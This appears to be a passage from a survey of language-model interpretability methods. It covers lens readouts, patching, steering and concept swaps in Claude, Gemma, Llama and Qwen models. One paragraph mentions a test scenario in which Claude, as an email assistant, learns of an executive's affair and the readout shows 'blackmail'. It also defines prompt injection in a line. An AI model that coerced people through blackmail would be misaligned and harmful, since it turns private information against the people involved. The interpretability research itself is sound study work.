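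Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model uses language-neutral concepts. Their results rule out concepts tied to the input language, but the tests would give the same results if the model always stored concepts in an English form. All five states would contain that form, and averaging would preserve it. Ambiguous words might distinguish the two accounts. If the model stores the concept as the English word "bank", a non-English prompt about a riverbank should sometimes lead to a mistranslation involving money.

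### Whether the lens exaggerates English

English tokens also have advantages unrelated to how the model stores concepts. They are common, and their vectors may be longer. Many English words are single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian words Wendler and colleagues used were. When the task was to repeat a word, English rose before every other language they tested except Chinese, for which every word was a single token. Some words are also identical in two languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, point out that "water" is both English and Dutch, so finding it in a readout doesn't show which language the model is using.

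Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states. One method does not use the vocabulary. It models the region that hidden states for each language usually occupy, then checks which region a new state most resembles. In the later layers, the logit lens gave more weight to English than this method or the tuned lens did. In Llama 3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the network, the logit lens showed a strong English component while the regional method already favoured the languages of the task.

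The disagreement means that a statement such as "this layer is mostly English" depends on the measurement as well as the model. It doesn't prove the lens wrong, because the tuned lens favours the output language as a result of its training, and the regional method may respond to the script or to how the text divides into tokens.

The amount of English in the readouts also varies between models. Schut and colleagues had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens beforehand. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya, the model trained on the most languages, and 71% in Gemma. In two of the four models, it appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as prepositions and articles. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason in Japanese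 had mostly Japanese tokens in its readouts from the early layers onwards. The paper treats these readouts as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

Some of what looks like English in the logit lens may be another language written in Latin letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite words from one script in another. When Llama 2 rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the logit lens showed pieces of "kaduva", the same Malayalam word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared. "Kaduva" isn't English, so the intermediate form can keep the original language and change only the script.

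They then used patching to find out what controls the script. They ran Llama 3.1 on sentences in Devanagari and on the same sentences in Latin letters, and copied the output of one attention head at a time between the runs. Five heads in the later layers stood out. Copying all five from the Devanagari run throughout the answer switched the script from Latin to Devanagari every time, while copying random sets of five did not. When they copied from the Latin run instead, many heads each had a weak effect, and no small group stood out.

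Gurgurov and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the model uses Latin script by default and has a compact mechanism for switching away from it. The patching is strong evidence about how the model selects a script, but weaker evidence about the role of the Latin-letter words in the lens, because changing the final script doesn't test whether the model used those words earlier in its computation.

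### English as a default and English as a concept

Qian and Scherrer's translation experiments suggest how a readout can mix up a language signal and a concept. They copied the last-position state from a prompt that asked for English into one that asked for another language. From about layer 15 or 16 of the 34-layer Gemma model, this switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, as did an average over many sentences, and all three raised the overlap with the correct English translation by about 30 points on a 100-point scale. The particular sentence's content started to transfer only at layer 17, and the choice of a specific non-English language only at layer 24.

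So at layer 16 the state contained a usable signal for English but little usable information about the sentence. If such a signal is present on prompts in other languages, it would raise the scores of English words in general. The score of "flower" would then have two parts:

w_flower · h = w_flower · z_concept + w_flower · z_English + …

Wendler and colleagues had noticed that the states in their experiment seemed to give high probability to English words as a group, which is consistent with this account. Qian and Scherrer describe English as the model's default, but their patches alone don't prove that, because the copied states came from prompts that explicitly asked for English.

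Other interventions link English more closely to the concept. Schut and colleagues added directions for a topic, such as animals, to the hidden states while a model was writing in another language. Directions computed from English sentences usually worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. They infer that the model selects words related to the topic in English. A simpler possibility is that the model handles English best, so English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all languages share.

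Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the English words in a readout affect the model's answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), and the J-lens readout in the middle layers included "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "big" and "bigger" lens vectors in the state with the amounts of the "long" and "longer" vectors, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The answer became 长 ("long").

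The edit changed only those directions, so it gives better evidence than a whole-state patch would that the words in the readout matter. The answer also stayed in Chinese, as expected if the model handles the concept separately from the output language. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model here "in some sense 'thinks in English'". But the lens would also show "big" for a language-neutral concept that lies close to the English word. Swapping the Chinese lens vectors at the same layers would be a useful comparison. If that worked equally well, the English labels would have no special status.

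Together, these experiments support the claim that several models use concepts that they can combine with different output languages, and that these concepts tend to lie close to English words in models trained mainly on English. No experiment described here shows that the models "work in English" in the sense of forming English sentences internally or inheriting the ambiguities of particular English words.

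### Testing a sequence of readings

Patching is more informative when it tests a detailed prediction from a lens reading. On the expression "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through Claude Opus 4.5, then 42, and then 49 in the final layers. Activation patching located the effects of these values at the same depths, so the model used them in the order the lens showed.

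In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested longer chains in small looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same few layers repeatedly. The models received a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, much like finding a person's mother, then her employer, then the employer's city. Training rewarded only the final answer. In one of the two designs, the logit lens showed each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that led to it, even for chains of 14 relations, although the model had trained on no more than 11.

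They then copied the state at the fifth relation from a prompt with the same relations but a different starting entity. If the state contains the fifth entity and the model builds on it, the rest of the chain should change accordingly. The lens showed the predicted new entity at the sixth relation in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer matched the prediction in 73.4%. Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the copied state can't have contained the later entities, and the model must have worked them out after the patch. At the twelfth relation, beyond the training range, the next entity changed as predicted in 56% of cases.

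The second design keeps the current entity at the position where the model gives its answer. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at that position with the state from another example, the model applied the next relation from the original example to the other example's entity. The result belonged to neither example's chain, so the patch can't simply have transferred a finished answer.

Even so, the states in this design contain more than names of entities and relations. After the model follows a relation, the state at that relation's position changes to mark it as used. On chains longer than any in training, replacing an unused relation's state with its later, used version reduced the accuracy of the next step to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between unused and used states restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

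## Changing a word's own direction and watching the answer

Copying a whole hidden state can show that the state matters, but not which of its contents changed the answer. A researcher can test the word that a lens shows by changing the state only along that word's lens vector. If the model uses "spider" to find the number of legs, removing "spider" from the state should make "8" less likely, and replacing it with "ant" should produce "6".

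### Steering, ablation and the coordinate swap

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Gurnee and colleagues used this edit to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could report a concept added to its hidden states. They told the model that they might implant a thought, added the J-lens vector for "lightning" at every token of the user's message, and asked what it detected. The model answered "lightning" and did not write the word earlier in its reply, so the vector made the word available without forcing the model to write it immediately. Across 100 concepts, the model named the implanted one in most trials.

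Ablation removes the state's component along v, using the same formula as amnesic probing. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. An equally large edit along another country's vector had a much smaller effect. The early "France" component seems to be necessary for avoiding the word but not for producing it.

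Both edits have a weakness as tests of an intermediate step. Many kinds of damage could make "8" less likely, and adding a large amount of "ant" might lead the model to write about ants whatever the question. The coordinate swap tests a more specific prediction by exchanging the amounts of two lens vectors. If the model uses the original concept, it should now give the other concept's answer.

Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The edit is

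c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying it by h gives two numbers, the amounts of the two vectors whose sum comes closest to h. The swap function exchanges these numbers, and multiplying the resulting change by V turns it back into a vector.

Suppose the state holds 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and a remainder r that is perpendicular to both:

h = 3 v_spider + 0.5 v_ant + r

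Then c is (3, 0.5), swap(c) is (0.5, 3), and the difference between them is (−2.5, 2.5). The edit subtracts 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 units of "ant":

h′ = 0.5 v_spider + 3 v_ant + r

The formula needs the pseudoinverse because lens vectors overlap. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0) and "ant" is (0.8, 0.6). Without r, a state with 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" is (3.4, 0.3), and its dot products with the two vectors are 3.4 and 2.9. These scores suggest that the state contains nearly as much "ant" as "spider". The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap, as in the earlier calculation for "spider" and "web", and recovers 3 and 0.5.

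Rearranging the formula shows how large the edit is:

h′ − h = (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

If the state contains little of either word, or similar amounts of both, the swap changes almost nothing. This matters when a swap fails.

### From eight legs to six

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" and "ant" vectors at every token position of the spider prompt, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6", even though the prompt still described an animal that spins webs. The simplest explanation is that later layers look up the number of legs for whichever animal the state contains. Across their two-hop prompts, swapping intermediates such as "spider" took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the change isn't just due to the "ant" vector including a little of "6".

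The swap also shows that "fight", in the couplet about the soldier, was a plan and not only an early guess at the rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model writes "coming" or "morning" before the rhyme word, so the rhyme word was already influencing its choice of those earlier words.

In a third example, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, with a note that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat that choice and reply with one letter. The J-lens listed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both.

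Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. A trial succeeded only if the answer that fits the new intermediate became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage would rarely produce the answer that fits the replacement, so even 54% is good evidence that lens vectors can control an intermediate step. The gap between the models is only eight prompts, too few to conclude that larger models rely on these vectors more.

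*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that Nanda's team replicated the core claims on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On smaller open models, Neuronpedia found it easy to overdo a swap and had to edit fewer layers to get the desired result. A swap's success rate therefore depends partly on how many layers the experimenter edits and how strongly.

### One swap for sixteen questions

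If "France" is one piece of information that many parts of the network read, the same swap should work for any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about a country's capital, main language and continent. All three answers changed to the ones for China.

They then ran the test on countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four items in each category. Swapping each item for each of the other three gives 12 trials per question and 192 in all. The new answer ranked first in 76 trials, but this overall rate of 40% doesn't describe any of the categories well. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, some of the time for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials for numbers.

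In most of the failed trials, the model kept its original answer, and the answer for the new item often appeared further down its list. The swap may have moved the state in the right direction but not far enough. Subtracting and adding twice as much raised the total from 76 to 101. In the spider example, doubling the edit would leave −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 units of "ant". The doubled edit no longer exchanges the two amounts, and it may produce a state that the model never encounters in ordinary text.

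Swaps also failed more often when the original state had a low cosine similarity with the source word's vector, which Gurnee and colleagues found to be a good predictor of success. This follows partly from the formula, because there is little to exchange when the state contains little "seven". Such a failure is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, because the edit barely changed the state.

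Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons why the numbers failed. The model may compute with small integers without using the lens directions, or its working representation of them may not line up with the vectors for number tokens. Number vectors did have an effect in another of their experiments, where the model had to report the length of a line of text. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from "46" to "65". The result of zero out of 48 therefore applies to number words as the subject of a question, and may not extend to numbers in general.

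Other failures may come from the vocabulary. The J-lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", only for fragments such as "tch". Gurnee and colleagues therefore had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word and stop just before it. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for other words, and adjusted the result for correlations among the state's entries. Swapping the resulting "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" vectors changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change.

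### How much of a concept lies along the lens vectors

A successful swap shows that the lens vectors can change an answer, but another direction for the same concept might do so just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues constructed concept vectors without the lens. For the intermediate "China", they collected prompts with different clues that imply China and different questions about it. They averaged the hidden states and subtracted the average over all intermediates.

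They then split each concept vector into two parts, the best approximation they could find using positive amounts of 25 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the concept vector's variance. They repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts, exchanging only one part at a time.

They ran a similar test on prompts that ask the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They took the concept vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", used 16 lens vectors for the approximation, and made all the edits the same size. Here the lens-aligned part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance.

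| What the researchers exchanged | Two-hop prompts: new answer ranked first | Naming prompts: new item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vectors | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The last row shows a test of where the remainder's effect comes from. Editing the remainder might cause later layers to recompute the new concept and write it along the lens vectors, which would change the answer. To prevent this, the researchers kept the amounts of the relevant lens vectors at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the edit had changed the answer mainly through the lens vectors.

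It is not very surprising that a small share of the variance has most of the effect, since J-lens vectors favour directions that later layers respond to, and much of the remaining variance may lie along directions that hardly affect anything. But a vector that generally makes the model more likely to say "France" will not necessarily produce the French answer to a question about, say, currency when it replaces the "China" vector.

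Holding the lens coordinates fixed blocks a route, but it also keeps the original "China" in place at every layer, where it competes with the edited remainder, so 6% may understate what the remainder can do. Comparing 61% with 28% is fairer, because each of those edits leaves the other part of the original concept in the state. That comparison supports the view that the lens directions are special for this kind of reasoning, but not that they are the only ones that matter.

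### Putting a word into the output and changing a step

Researchers were editing decoded intermediate answers well before the J-lens. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to two open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, as they answered two-hop questions. On average, the intermediate answer's score peaked in earlier layers than the final answer's score. The researchers then edited the hidden state at the last position to test whether the intermediate answer affected the final one.

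In the spider prompt, Li and colleagues' edit would make the logit-lens score of "spider" the lowest of any token and leave the other scores unchanged. The effect is the resulting fall in the probability of "8". They found such effects in the middle layers and concluded that the intermediates help cause the answers.

However, the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has entries, so no edit can change one score and leave all the others unchanged. The pseudoinverse finds the edit that comes closest, which also shifts the scores of related words. Those shifts could cause some of the fall in "8". A swap has similar side effects, but to succeed it must produce a particular new answer as well as weaken the old one.

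Li and colleagues also looked at questions the models got wrong even though they could answer each half separately. Asked for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "Los Angeles" or "New York". The logit lens showed the United States only at the last layer, presumably too late for the model to look up its capital. This agrees with the intervention result, because if the model uses the intermediate answer, it should make errors when that answer appears late or weakly.

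In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also tested lens directions, but to find out which interpretability methods let a researcher steer a model's text. They chose ten simple topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". For the two older lenses, they raised the topic word's score to a multiple of the highest score on the list, then used a pseudoinverse to turn the edited scores back into a hidden state. They counted the intervention as a success if the word appeared in the model's text.

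They compared the lenses with probes, with steering vectors computed from pairs of contrasting sentences, and with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions from hidden states, which people or another model then have to label. To make the comparison fair, Bhalla and colleagues measured success against the size of the change to the hidden state:

edit size = |h′ − h| / |h|

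Across four models, the logit lens and the tuned lens generally did best. One exception was a supervised method, available for only one of the models, that learns a direction for each labelled concept. When the text stayed about as coherent as normal, the two lenses succeeded around 50% and 60% of the time. Stronger edits made the model repeat "yoga" over and over. Asking the model to talk about the topic beat every method on the combination of success and coherence.

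The probes had classified held-out sentences with 100% accuracy but needed much larger edits than the lenses, so a direction that detects a topic perfectly can still work poorly for producing it. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned incidental features of the training sentences.

This success measure favors the logit lens, whose vector for "yoga" is the one the model's last step uses to score "yoga". Adding that vector at a late layer therefore raises the score almost directly. The test shows that the edit makes the model write the word, but it is weak evidence about whether the edit changes any reasoning about yoga. The edits for the lenses were nearly perpendicular to those for sparse autoencoders, even where both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that the lenses pick up what the model is about to write, while the other methods pick up what the text already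 contains.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It says that J-lens vectors are useful for intervention and that logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors largely are not. Both conclusions can be right if writing a word and changing an intermediate step require different directions.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their prompts gave five worked examples and then a question such as "Q: France / A:", to which the model answers "Paris". To make it answer "Tokyo", they could push the state at the last token towards "Tokyo", or replace "France" with "Japan" in the state at the "France" token and let the model find the capital.

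The push added a vector with the same norm as the hidden state. Adding the logit-lens vector put the chosen word first for at least 90% of items from layer 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens vector reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30 of 34. At the layers where the logit-lens push worked best, it succeeded for every item, while the J-lens push succeeded for at most 7%.

Replacing the country gave the reverse result. Zahedi and colleagues removed the state's component along the old word's direction and added twice as much along the new word's direction. On questions about capitals, this produced the new answer for 73% of pairs with J-lens directions and 2% with logit-lens directions. On questions about which company makes a product, the rates were 45% and 16%. Random edits of the same size succeeded for at most 1% of pairs.

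The J-lens vector is by construction the direction that raises a word's average score fastest, but only for small changes, and adding a vector as long as the state itself is a very large change. The average also covers later positions, whereas the intervention has to work on the very next token. These two differences may explain why the J-lens vector failed to make the model output the word. Zahedi and colleagues interpret the vector as an input to further computation, which later layers turn into the word. In the early and middle layers, it has little in common with the logit-lens vector for the same word; their cosine similarity was 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20.

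### Where the J-lens vector is the wrong one

The same Gemma experiments show how a swap can fail even though the model uses the concept. As a benchmark, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole state at the "France" token with the state from a prompt that said "Japan", which worked for 99% of pairs on capitals and 95% on companies. On a separate set of pairs at the same layers, the J-lens swap achieved 79% of what the whole-state copy did on capitals and 62% on companies, although it changed the state by only 1 to 5% of its length.

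Copying the whole state still worked for 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of English-to-French translation pairs, while swaps with either lens succeeded for at most 7%. The state at the word's own token therefore contained the information needed for the answer, but the lens vectors for the two words did not capture it.

The readouts showed the same problem. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second from the first layer on. In the antonym and translation prompts, it ranked the word only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower, which Zahedi and colleagues attribute to the averaging. "France" has similar effects in most texts, but the effects of "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, vary more and partly cancel out in the average until the context has settled which sense applies.

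One proposal is to check whether the J-lens shows a word at its own token before using that word's vector for a swap. For example, when asked for the antonym of "undue", the model answers "due". Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens showed only formatting tokens for both words, and the swap failed. From layer 21 onwards, later tokens already carried the information, so editing the original word had no effect. This was the only one of 100 antonym pairs for which a J-lens swap succeeded.

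The successful swap of "big" for "long" in Claude does not contradict this, because it replaced the English equivalent of the answer, whereas the Gemma edits replaced the word in the question, whose opposite the model still had to find.

On two-hop questions, the direction for a place name worked much better. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Gemma model answered "Austin" with a probability of 92%. Replacing the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at the "Dallas" token changed the answer to "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%. On larger sets of such questions, swaps at the city's token could redirect 92 to 98% of answers.

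### When one word covers only part of the concept

An image can introduce a concept to a model without any word naming it. Huang and Wang showed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a Canadian flag and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Canada" and "Australia". The model changed its answer to "Australia" when asked which country the flag represents, but still said "Ottawa" when asked for that country's capital.

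An experimenter who had asked only the first question would have concluded that the swap replaced the country. It had replaced the name, but not what the model used to find the capital. Huang and Wang therefore edited many directions at once. For each country, they selected up to 25 tokens whose vectors best reconstructed the difference between its hidden state and the average for other countries. The set for Canada included "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". If P projects a state onto the combined directions for both countries, the edit is

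h′ = (h_Canada − P h_Canada) + P h_Australia

This replaces the part of the Canadian state along those directions with the corresponding part from a run on the Australian flag, and leaves the rest unchanged. The answer about the capital changed to "Canberra". Over a larger set of flags, using five selected tokens per country redirected nearly every capital answer. Using about eight alternative forms of the country's name, including adjectives and translations, redirected fewer than half. Adding more names for the country was therefore less effective than adding directions for the other things the state contained.

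The larger edit is also less specific because it copies in everything the Australian state contains along those directions. The more directions it covers, the closer it comes to patching the whole state. Huang and Wang excluded tokens for the capital from the selection, which makes it less likely that the edit just copied in "Canberra". But some information about the answer could still be copied, because lens vectors overlap. The result shows that a group of lens directions contains usable information about the country, but it is weaker evidence about the single direction for the country's name.

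When the same edit changed Ireland to Tunisia, four of six answers changed as intended, including the capital from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND". The answers for the internet domain and the calling code did not. Calling codes were also the hardest to change across a larger set of flags, but copying the whole state produced the intended answer to every question. Some of the information the model uses for certain facts about a country therefore seems to lie outside even the larger sets of directions.

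Huang and Wang also tested whether these directions were sufficient and necessary. They ran the model on a plain grey image, for which it could not name the right capital, and restored only the country's selected directions from the run on the flag. With 35 tokens, this recovered about 85% of the correct answers. They then did the reverse, replacing those directions in the flag run with their values from the grey image. The model still gave most of its original answers, and the directions were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases.

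The model could evidently produce the right capital without the selected directions, perhaps because other parts of the state contained the same information. In all three model families tested, the share of answers that depended on the selected directions fell as the models got larger.

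## Readable words that are not used, and used information that is not readable

A model can depend on a lens direction in one task but not in another, even when the text, the word and the edit stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short prose passages whose language is obvious but never named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top three J-lens words at some positions in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared about equally often in each task.

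The researchers then swapped "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
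| Say whether the language switches (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Over the eight passages, reports and inferences changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, while the last two tasks hardly changed. The same high score for "Spanish" therefore marks something that controls one behaviour and has no visible effect on another. A vector pointing in the wrong direction probably doesn't explain the failures, since the same vector turned "Hola" into "Bonjour".

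The failures are still less decisive than the successes. The researchers edited the question's tokens, not the passage's, and a model that is continuing a passage can attend to the Spanish words in it. It may have relied on the "Spanish" direction at those unedited tokens. The question about switching is an even weaker test, because a swap exchanges the amounts of two languages. If the state held a lot of "Spanish" and some "French" before the swap, it held a lot of "French" and some "Spanish" afterwards. Both languages were still present, so "Yes" was still the right answer.

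Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) find the pattern consistent with a theory of human consciousness in which routine processing runs separately from flexible thought. However, it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are automatic. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-hop questions but hardly fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. It also fell sharply on trivia questions, although recalling a single fact sounds routine. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will depend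 on the lens vectors.

### One word at two depths

The experiment on sentences that imply a country, such as France, shows that the effect of a word also depends on the layer. Besides the earlier middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues ablated "France" in a later band, with a different result. Layers are numbered here from 0 to 100 by depth:

| Layers edited | When asked to name the implied country | When asked to name a different one |
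|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | About as likely to say "France" | About five times as likely to say "France" |
| 75–92 | Less likely to say "France" | Even less likely to say "France" than before |

In the later band, the vector seems to make the model more likely to output the word. A researcher who tested only the naming question in the earlier band would conclude that the model does not use "France" there.

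The test covered 63 items on which the model already did well. It gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when naming it and at most 15% when avoiding it. Since the model rarely failed on these items, almost any damage might have made it fail to avoid the word more often. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the control edit, along another concept's vector, had a much smaller effect.

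### Line lengths and verb tenses

A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width needs some measure of how long the current line is. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to report that length, to give only the first letter of the number, or to continue the text. In each task, they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties at every position. When the task was to report the length, this changed the answer from "46" to "65".

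When the model reported the length, numbers appeared among the top three J-lens words at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and the swap changed the answer to "S". Numbers appeared at even more positions in this task, although the model never wrote one, so the readings did not just reflect upcoming output. When the model continued the text, no numbers appeared. It still broke the line at about the right place, and the swap did not move the break. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

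The line break shows that the model had usable information about length that did not appear in the word lists. The failed swap adds less evidence than it seems to, because without "forty-six" in the state there was nothing to exchange. Unlike the language swap, this edit covered every position, so the model could not have used an unedited "forty-six" from elsewhere in the text. Together, the empty readout and the unmoved break show that the model does not store the length along the number vectors when it only has to wrap a line, but they don't show where it does store it.

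In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda's team reports repeating experiments on Qwen, but these include neither the language test nor the line-width test. The results of both tests come from a few passages and one developer's models.

Grammar gives similar results. Gurnee and colleagues put different questions before the same passage. When they asked for the next word where an adjective was needed, the model output "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Only the question had changed, so it must have caused the difference. They found the same contrast for verb tense, British spelling, formality, tone and grammatical number.

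The researchers also compared the readout with a probe. To build one for tense, they took the average difference between hidden states for past-tense and present-tense sentences, then removed the part that lay along 25 lens vectors. A past-tense sentence moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. By contrast, when they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the ranking, but the probe for Python code hardly moved. Across four properties, with 24 texts for each, such instructions typically raised the readout for the property's name by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline.

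So a high score for "python" may reflect what someone asked the model to imagine, and the model's state may clearly record the tense even when "past" scores low. The probe does not prove that the model uses this record, because the researchers did not edit the state along the probe's direction. The evidence of use is that the model's next words had the right tense, but another record of the tense could have produced them.

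A single sum can contain both kinds of error. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a method that breaks hidden states down into lens vectors found "seventeen", but never the plain number 2. It found "doubled" instead, as though the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Swaps produced these results:

- Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" made 70 the top answer, as 21 × 3 + 7 would give.
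- Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, as 63 × 2 + 7 would give.
- Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, as 63 + 7 would give.
- Replacing 17 or 4 had essentially no effect.

"Seventeen" was therefore readable without controlling the answer. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first addition takes place outside the lens directions. But they applied these swaps only in the upper half of the network. If the model had already added 4 and 17 in earlier layers, swapping either number would not change the answer, whatever directions had held them. The swap of "doubled" for "tripled" also shows that searching for an expected word can fail, since someone checking only for "2" would have missed the operation.

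### Concepts that take more than one token

Some information is hard to read because the vocabulary has no token for it. In one test, Claude acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair. The J-lens lists "black" and "ext" at one position, and a reader has to guess that "black" is the start of "blackmail". "Prompt injection", which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".

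To address this, Gurnee and colleagues extended the averaging method behind their "Tchaikovsky" vector to about 12,700 common words. They call the result the template lens. For a word w, its vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average hidden state at the end of passages that lead up to w, and μ is the average over the passages for all words. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together. The small number λ keeps the inverse stable.

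A result in statistics called Stein's lemma explains why this might resemble a J-lens vector. Let g(x) be the probability that the model says w next when its hidden state is x. If the states follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is the average effect of a small change in the state on the chance of saying w, which is close to what the J-lens measures. The right side needs no derivatives. If g is 1 just before w and 0 elsewhere, the average on the right is proportional to μ_w − μ, which gives the template formula apart from λ and a constant factor.

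The approximation can fail predictably because real hidden states are not normally distributed and the next word also depends on states at other positions. If the state were a single number, the right side would be the covariance of g and x divided by the variance of x, which is the slope of a regression line. The template lens is therefore closer to a regression than to a derivative. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes produces the answer prematurely in early layers.

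The template lens recovers longer words. It gives "blackmail" at the position where the J-lens gives "black". On a prompt whose unstated intermediate is photosynthesis, it ranks the whole word first, while the J-lens gives "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested the template lens on 126 prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens. The J-lens found fewer of the intermediates as they got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's fragments did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same trend over 112 pairs of words, so the template vectors could change the model's answers as well as provide better labels.

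The template lens has its own drawbacks. Researchers must choose its vocabulary in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each word. The same few words top its lists for many unrelated texts, and the researchers delete them. At the final layer, where a good readout should match the model's output, the lens's top ten words include the model's next word only 67% of the time.

A different vocabulary can also expose different concepts. Many Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary express meanings that take a phrase in English. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda's team reports that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appear in Qwen's J-lens readouts on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it became less likely to recognise a pun. For example, the steered model answered "A boiled egg every morning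 is hard to beat" with praise for the nutritional value of eggs. However, ablating the tokens had little effect, and Nanda warns that steering may be breaking the model. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states that single-token vectors cannot reveal.

### Readers that learn what not to report

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and is trained to answer questions about them in ordinary sentences, so it is not limited to a fixed word list. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can fail to mention a concept because of a fault in the oracle, not because the concept is missing from the hidden states.

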